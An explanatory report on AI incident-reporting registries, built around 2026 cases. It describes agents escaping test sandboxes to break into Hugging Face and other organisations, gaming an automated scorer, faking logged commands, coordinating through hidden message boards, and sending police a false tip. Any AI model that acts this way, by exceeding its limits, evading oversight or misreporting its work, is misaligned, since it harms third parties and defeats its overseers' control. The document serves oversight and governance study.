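# Sharing AI incident data: voluntary federated registries and mandated central registries

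## What an incident registry does, and the two choices behind its design

An AI incident registry is an organised store of records about things that went wrong with AI systems, with rules on who may submit and read them. An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared current definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near misses. Some registries also hold evaluation data, which are the results and records of tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards.

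Other industries have long kept such registries. NASA, for example, has collected confidential reports from American aviation staff since the 1970s. There are two broad plans for AI. In the first, developers choose whether to report to qualified intermediaries, which are outside bodies that meet stated criteria, analyse the reports and pass on the lessons. This plan is federated, meaning that several independent bodies hold records and exchange or combine them under shared rules. In the second, the law requires developers to report to a central hub, a single body that holds all the records. Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

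### Why one firm's failure is useful to another

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own test records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had known about the incidents, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either.

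The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and Claude mostly assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic knew of four incidents when it later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and it found no others as serious. The same partner had built the evaluations in which all four occurred. Other developers would want to know that, since a firm that builds test environments may well have several customers.

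No registry was involved in this case. OpenAI published an account, and people at Anthropic acted on it. This worked because OpenAI chose to publish, though it may have had little choice, since Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). No outside party had detected Anthropic's April failure. OpenAI's account gave Anthropic a reason to look and something specific to look for. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda for the field, ranks this kind of sharing as its second most important priority, on the grounds that firms now learn such lessons in isolation and share them inconsistently, if at all.

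Near misses can teach the same lessons, and they are far more common. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and health care, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If one of the Claude models had reached the internet and done nothing more, the open connection would have been just as worth reporting.

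### Who holds the facts, and what a report contains

In the July cases, each party had different information. Anthropic had the transcripts, Irregular knew how it had set up the environment, and the victims had the records of their own systems. Once a model is on the market, deployers, the companies that use it in their own products or operations, also have information. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that deployers' records may reveal failures that the developer's evaluations did not anticipate. Automated monitoring alone is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

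Aviation gives some idea of what extra reporters add. In a study that Wei and Heim describe, the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) captured an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that other sources had already submitted.

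*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every AI reporting duty it surveyed requires a single actor to report on what that actor controls, so nobody assembles a complete account. Public databases cannot provide one either, because they depend on press coverage. They miss incidents that nobody reported and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own data.

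The forms vary a great deal in the detail they require. A report in California needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply much more, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025): a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. Sidhu and colleagues drafted a template in which reporters mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown, describe what the system did separately from any theory of why, and add follow-up reports under the same identifier.

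The forms differ because people disagree about what a report is for. California's four items are enough for an official to learn that something has happened, but they will rarely let an engineer at another company work out whether her own systems have the same fault.

That difficulty grows with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent would need. The list goes beyond a single input and output to include the full message history, everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the tools it used and those it could have used, and the autonomy it exercised compared with the autonomy its designers intended. The paper is about attacks on agents, but it suggests that the same description could serve for the OpenAI and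 Anthropic cases. In the Anthropic cases, a reader would need both the sentence in the prompt that denied internet access and the network setting that contradicted it. Sharing this much detail is risky because logs contain trade secrets and personal data, and an attacker might even stage an incident to force a disclosure. The paper therefore distinguishes the evidence a firm should keep from the evidence it should hand over, but does not specify which evidence belongs in each group.

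### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. It runs in several directions, its purpose is prevention, and it depends on trust.
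- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, and usually a law or an agreement compels it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time and mostly inside the affected company.

Response includes Anthropic's decision to halt its cyber evaluations on the first day of its search and its subsequent alerts to Irregular and the affected organisations. OpenAI's public announcement doesn't fit any of the three categories very well. Wei and Heim call such a release a disclosure, which goes from one party to many, whereas a report goes from one party to one other.

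The Forum insists on the distinction because a rule written for one activity can undermine another. Companies will say less in a sharing forum if a remark there might trigger a legal duty to report. A reporting deadline based on the assumption that the company has already found the root cause will produce unreliable reports. An authority that receives reports may also still lack the staff to act on them.

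More contentiously, the Forum holds that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels, because a broad duty to report would bury serious reports under trivial ones. The Forum's members are the companies that such a duty would bind, so its view should be treated with some caution. But Wei and Heim also found that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues cite an opposing view from Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who want a duty to report every incident and near miss. One argument for such a broad duty is that small harms can add up to a serious one that no single report would reveal.

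### Two separate choices

Whether to mandate reporting and whether to centralize it are separate choices, and all four combinations exist, although debate tends to pair "voluntary" with "federated" and "mandated" with "central". Whether to compel reports depends on whether companies will report without being required to. California's office of emergency services (Cal OES) gives this reason for its mandate. Its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. This supports requiring reports but doesn't settle how many bodies should receive them, which depends on who holds the facts, who has the expertise to interpret them and whom the reporters trust.

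| | One central body | Several bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, for American aviation staff | Patient safety organizations, for American health-care providers |
| Mandated | California's Office of Emergency Services, for frontier developers | National authorities of EU member states, for providers of high-risk AI systems |

Real systems do not always fit into one cell, and the EU's fits into two. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities from 2 August 2026, while providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to a single body, the European Commission's AI Office. A system can also combine central intake with distributed handling. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, one of Wei and Heim's examples, takes reports of incidents ranging from chemical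 spills to railway accidents and routes each one to the agency responsible.

Several bodies that collect incident reports form a federation only if they share rules for joining their records. Otherwise, reporting is just fragmented. In American cybersecurity, for example, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate one another.

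### Learning and accountability

The purpose of a registry shapes its rules at least as much as either of these choices. Wei and Heim describe any reporting system along seven dimensions, and policy goal comes first. A system for learning aims to prevent future harm by getting people to change their products and practices. A system for accountability aims to hold someone responsible for past harm, through corrective orders or penalties, and to deter carelessness. The other six dimensions are:

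- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security;
- how close the event came to harm, from a hazard in the system through a near miss to actual injury;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous;
- what follows a report: sharing with trusted parties, publication, an audit or regulatory action.

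A registry's goal affects the rest of its design. People who design for learning want reports of near misses, and the best witness to a near miss is often the person who almost caused it, so they protect that person. They may promise confidentiality, or de-identify reports by removing details that would reveal the reporter, the firm or the people affected. They may offer a safe harbour, a legal promise that a report in good faith will bring no penalty or a smaller one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or regulatory credit for AI firms that disclose near misses. They may also secure privilege, a rule that keeps a report out of court. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from discovery by opposing lawyers. Finally, they may give the registry to a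 body that cannot punish anyone, which is why the FAA handed its confidential reporting system to NASA.

Almost all of these protections hinder accountability. A regulator who wants to assign responsibility needs names, must be free to investigate and act on reports, and benefits most from reports of serious harm. Anonymous reports make follow-up difficult or impossible. Mandatory reporting also suits accountability better, and there is some evidence that it changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because firms became more careful. The conflict is clearest in a voluntary scheme that sends reports straight to an agency that can levy fines, because few firms would use it. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with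 both goals may need two systems.

Pustozerova and colleagues offer an apparent counterexample, the EU's 2014 aviation regulation, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with compulsory de-identification and non-punitive treatment of reporters. But the two positions are closer than they seem. The regulation shows that a duty to report can serve learning, but it doesn't show that one file can serve both the safety analyst and the prosecutor. Wei and Heim's own classification supports this reading. They class the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, as a learning system, although aircraft operators must notify it of accidents. They class the channel through which patients can voluntarily report bad reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration as an accountability system.

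Two systems with the same goal, in the same cell of the table, can fare very differently. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, modelled on its aviation system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Comparing designs therefore requires four further questions. The first is who takes part, and what they gain or risk by it. The second is whether records from different sources can be combined, which requires a common format, an agreed set of definitions and fields that makes the reports comparable. The third is on what terms the data are shared. This is usually settled by a data-sharing agreement, a contract that fixes what the parties share, with whom, for which uses and under what confidentiality. The fourth is who governs the registry, with the power to admit members, change the rules and decide what the public may see.

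## The United States in 2026: company disclosures and a new federal reporting channel

The AI agent incidents of 2026 became public one at a time, through blog posts, press releases and the work of outside researchers. Developers had no federal registry to report them to. In October the government began building a reporting channel, which was still voluntary in early December.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

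Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected earlier that week in part of its production systems. Hugging Face told law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the break-in, but it didn't know which model powered them.

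OpenAI didn't know at first either that the models were its own. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. On 17 July, after hearing about the breach, it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether any OpenAI data was at risk. On 19 July an internal alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

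Each company therefore held only part of the evidence for several days. Hugging Face's public post gave no server or account names, so readers at OpenAI had nothing to match against their own records. The companies might have made the connection sooner if they had exchanged such details confidentially, provided that Hugging Face had found the server name by then.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work in isolation left notes for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using an internal software server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Responders investigating a second alert on 5 July found that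 agents had taken administrator control of that server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered. The May team's observations had not reached them in a form they could use.

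On 6 July, a day after discovering the compromised server, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the flaw that the agents had exploited. Security teams have long reported software flaws to vendors, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting what its agents had done with the flaw. The public heard nothing about the agents' actions until 21 July.

That first announcement was quick and partly wrong. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The later investigation found a different main motive, and according to the August report, the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Early accounts of complicated events often need correcting, which is a good reason to want follow-up reports under the same identifier, as Sidhu and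 colleagues propose. OpenAI updated its post on 28 July, adding that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services and that it was still notifying service owners.

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI asked two outside groups to study what the agents had done: METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

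The investigators found that roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given test problems that were impossible to solve. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

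The investigators established much less about OpenAI. The company limited the study period to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the sighting in late May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the company's handling of the incident and its planned fixes, so the investigators had no mandate to assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier or warned anyone. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public timeline of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI alone.

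The evidence also had limits. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which it thinks capture a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found errors in these agents' work and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

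OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the text. METR writes that any removal important to its conclusions is noted in the text. Its staff worried that a damaging report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

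According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could first publish the basic facts from narrower inquiries.

### The wiki, the disclosure policy and the October report

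Outsiders disclosed the next OpenAI case. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts that AI agents had made on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

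The wiki case is a better test of voluntary disclosure than the Hugging Face one, because this time OpenAI had a real choice, and it stayed silent until others published. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

OpenAI published its promised disclosure policy on 16 September. As AFP reported in The Standard, the company committed to reporting unauthorised actions by its models, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development to deployment. An incident counts even if it harmed no one and is not part of a pattern. This definition is much broader than the harm-based definitions of the EU and the OECD. OpenAI released six earlier cases with the policy, none with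 significant consequences. In one, from May, a model answering a question created a source on the internet and then cited it.

A registry for learning would want low-stakes cases like these, and the press would never have found most of them. But OpenAI applies its own criteria to its own records, and outsiders cannot tell whether a month without reports was a month without incidents. OpenAI took about four months to disclose the two cases from May that AFP describes.

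On 9 October, Anthropic reported milder incidents than those it had disclosed in July. According to *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, Claude models had submitted forms they should not have, exploited basic software flaws to run commands, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it named none of those affected, at the request of some of them.

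The names of two affected agencies still became public. The Philadelphia police announced that a Claude model had sent them an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and that a spam filter had caught it. The State Department confirmed that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all of them incomplete, and that none had been processed.

Even the dates of those applications are in doubt. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), on a partisan conservative site, cites a State Department official as saying that 19 arrived in August 2025 and one in May 2026. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, puts all of them between May and August 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, also gives May and August. An error in one year would explain the conflict, since 19 applications in August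 2026 would fit all three accounts. A registry with a required date field would have made someone resolve the discrepancy.

### How long the delays were

The table lists four cases with reasonably firm dates. The dates for the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's July disclosure come from the companies' own reports. The dates for the two October cases come from press reports citing the police, the State Department and the White House.

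| Case | Event | Developer found it | Notice to those affected | Developer published | First event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 days |
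| Visa applications | Probably May–August | Late September | 8–9 October | 9 October | Probably 4 to 5 months |

Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July but had reached only two of the three organisations when it published. It later said that it had notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, so it already knew of the intrusion when the notice of 20 July identified who was responsible.

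In every row, most of the delay passed before the developer knew anything was wrong. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. It took more than 80 days to find the earliest of its April intrusions and another three to send the notices. A rule that starts a deadline when the developer discovers an incident would have saved about a week in Philadelphia and almost no time in the July cases. Requiring developers to search test records regularly would have saved months. In the wiki episode, however, a reporting deadline would have mattered, because the company knew and said nothing.

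Late notice also means that evidence can be lost before the affected organisation knows to save it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga notes that companies commonly keep system logs for about 90 days. On that schedule, Philadelphia learned of the tip nine days before the relevant logs would have been deleted, and at least one of the organisations that Claude entered in April may have lost some of its logs by late July. The article also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach of a Medicare portal, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but it cites no company document for either delay.

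### What the disclosures achieved and missed

Voluntary publication quickly spread knowledge between rival companies. OpenAI made its disclosure a day after it had linked its agents to Hugging Face, and this prompted Anthropic's search. Meta has also disclosed a case in which a model reached beyond its test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The reports were also far more detailed than any existing legal form. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, while California requires four items.

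But each company decided what to disclose. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI offered an update of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's full report, published in August, contained no code and omitted the prompt that its researchers had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A prompt's wording can matter a great deal, as it did in Anthropic's cases.

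The total number of incidents is unknown. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. Its author's tally exceeds 80, but that may be too high, since it depends on what counts as a separate incident and the author sells security services. There is no common list to check it against.

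Patterns across companies are even harder to see. METR mentions in a footnote that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. Agents' contact with government websites is another such pattern. Before Anthropic's October report, OpenAI had disclosed unintended contact between its agents and the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The research lab Transluce had also recorded a crude, failed attack on the Department of Education's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's. These facts came out separately, and no one was responsible for putting them together.

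The largest gap is in warnings before harm. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If other developers had heard about it then, Anthropic might have searched its own records in June. But a registry alone would not have made that happen, because the people at OpenAI who could have filed a report did not understand that what their colleagues had seen was a warning.

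### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The first federal response barely touched on reporting. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, two pages long. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI; an order of the same day told federal agencies to use it.) Mascellino lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

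- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

Information about a failure therefore passes from engineers to auditors to directors. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the victim, the government or another developer. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and those meetings could become a place to share lessons. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

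On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The tone changed on 9 October, the day of Anthropic's report, when the task force declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It said the process was "not optional". In a further statement the following week, it warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

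It is unclear what law, if any, supports the October demand. PJ Media pointed out that the task force named no penalty for companies that do not respond. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 17 October, Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reports. This suggests that the October demand was not already a mandate.

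The demand arose from incidents that Anthropic had found itself and reported to the government. The White House responded with a public statement about "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. The Philadelphia police had fair grounds to complain about the delay, but another company with a similar discovery may have noticed that the developer that came forward was rebuked.

At the October meeting the task force gave Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, the job of designing a process through which developers would alert officials to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. (A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.)

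### A definition and a voluntary channel

On 16 October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document, which lawyers at Epstein Becker Green summarise in the National Law Review, is most useful for its two definitions.

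A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that breach their operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether those limits define the task or preserve human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The source of a control incident is an AI system, so it can also be a cybersecurity incident if the target is a computer system or its information, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

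Hoefer stresses that a control incident counts even if no outsider was harmed. OpenAI's agents were breaching their isolation in May 2026, and on 27 June responders knew that agents in a cyber test were passing messages through an internal server. Under the October definition, OpenAI would have had an incident to report two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

Whether an event counts as a control incident depends largely on whether the agent's actions were "uninstructed". If an outsider tricks an agent with a malicious prompt, or someone has built a hidden backdoor into the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The visa applications fit the definition well because the model was given a practice form to fill in and submitted the real one. Anthropic's intrusions from April onwards are harder to classify.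 Claude was told to break into a target, with no stated limits on where to look, and Anthropic regards the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. But the prompt described a simulation, which arguably set an implicit limit, and one of the agencies' examples is an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error. Two careful companies could classify the same event differently, which would make totals based on their reports unreliable.

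Under the practices, developers should first notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach others, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. Developers should then file any reports the law already requires, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA. After that, they may voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Under this guidance, voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

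The list of federal recipients is getting long. A developer whose agent breaks into another company might report to CISA and law enforcement, then to the two voluntary offices, and later through whatever process Michael designs. Hoefer thinks the task force and the agencies have different scopes, since the task force is also interested in jailbreaks and other misuse. That division may prove sensible, but companies will have to decide during a crisis which category an event belongs in.

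Two omissions from the document could discourage reports. First, it does not address legal privilege, so the Epstein Becker Green lawyers advise companies to have counsel direct investigations where appropriate. Hoefer explains that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to another developer. Second, it neglects the victims. The TechRadar article objects that the practices address companies that train or test agents, although the organisations the agents have hit were doing neither at the time. A developer can see which commands its agent sent, but often only the owner of the receiving system can see what they did, and the practices give that owner no clear role in the record.

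NIST plans to revise its standard guidance on incident response, set up a community for exchanging lessons, and examine what AI incident reports should contain, according to a road map reported by MeriTalk. The road map followed a workshop with more than 400 participants and has no deadlines.

### Deadlines, lapsed bills and the February recommendations

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance. CNA (2026) reported the White House's list of these commitments. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor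 model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines concerns reporting incidents to anyone outside the company. An auditor may well find unreported incidents, but under the accord the findings go to the board.

In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a public database of voluntarily reported AI security and safety incidents. A House bill that year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST study the need for voluntary reporting. Neither bill would have required developers to report anything, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The October practices have since created a voluntary channel without legislation, but not the public database that the Senate bill proposed.

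Whether reporting becomes compulsory at the federal level now depends first on the task force, which has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. MeriTalk counts from the task force's creation on 4 October, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027, while Stan counts from the meeting on 15 October, which makes it 12 February.

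## Two industry exchanges: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

While the task force prepares its recommendations, some AI companies already exchange safety findings privately. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a confidential sharing agreement since March 2025. In August 2026, a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Joining either is voluntary, but SAFE's members would have to report certain failures on a timetable, while the Forum's members choose what to share and when.

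### What the Forum's members agreed to

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build a sharing mechanism. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff then spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and legal protections. As a simpler interim measure, the Forum made sure the right researchers at the other firms knew about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's published reports on malicious users.

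The Forum's public documents summarise the agreement without reproducing it. The agreement's main terms specify who may take part, what information they may share and what recipients may do with it.

Only member firms take part. In testimony to Congress in June, the Forum's executive director still put their number at six (Meserole, 2026). The information they share must fall into one of three categories.

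- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers are, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

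The third category gives developers a confidential way to exchange evaluation findings. Suppose a company's tests show that its unreleased model can break into industrial control systems. Rivals with similarly capable models would want to know this before their own release, and would want to know how the company built the test. A public report may arrive too late for them and may leave out details that an attacker could use.

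None of the three categories plainly covers a developer's own operational mistakes. For example, a test network that someone left connected to the internet is not a flaw in a model, an outside threat or a dangerous capability. An agent's use of the connection might qualify as evidence of autonomy, but the network setting itself would not fit easily into any category.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief:

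1. detecting threats and building up intelligence about attackers;
2. developing models more safely, for instance by generating training data that closes a known safety gap;
3. preparing incident response plans;
4. designing safety and security evaluations, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
5. strengthening safeguards against known methods of attack;
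6. conducting safety research;
7. writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures;
8. improving systems that monitor for anomalous behaviour or misuse;
9. finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

The brief repeatedly states that recipients may use the shared information only for safety or security, so the contributor in effect grants a limited licence. For example, a company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may train its model to resist them, but may not use them to show customers how weak a competitor's safeguards are.

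That limit helps protect intellectual property. Test questions, safeguard designs and facts about unreleased models are often trade secrets, which the law protects only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company that gave such material to rivals without a contract could lose that protection. Companies usually avoid this with an agreement that lets the contributor keep ownership and requires recipients to keep the material confidential. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, but it doesn't explain how.

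The limit on use is also hard to police. Tasks that measure how well a model operates on its own can also be used to train a more autonomous model. Engineers who learn how a rival tests for something can't easily forget it when they return to product work. The Forum's summaries mention no audit of what recipients do with the information and no penalty for misusing it.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, but it can help rivals collude without an explicit deal. For example, if cement makers can all see each other's next price list, they can all keep prices high. Courts therefore look at what kind of information the firms exchange, how recent and specific it is, and how many competitors the market has. Exchanges of prices, costs, output and future plans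 carry the most risk, especially in a market with only a few sellers.

Frontier AI is a market with few sellers, and a safety finding can reveal a developer's business plans. Suppose one developer tells five rivals in March that its unreleased model can carry out a complete cyberattack alone. The warning also reveals how far along the developer's next product is. If all six then agreed not to release any model that capable before the autumn, they would be agreeing to restrict output. The delay might be wise on safety grounds, but arranging it privately would be a serious legal risk.

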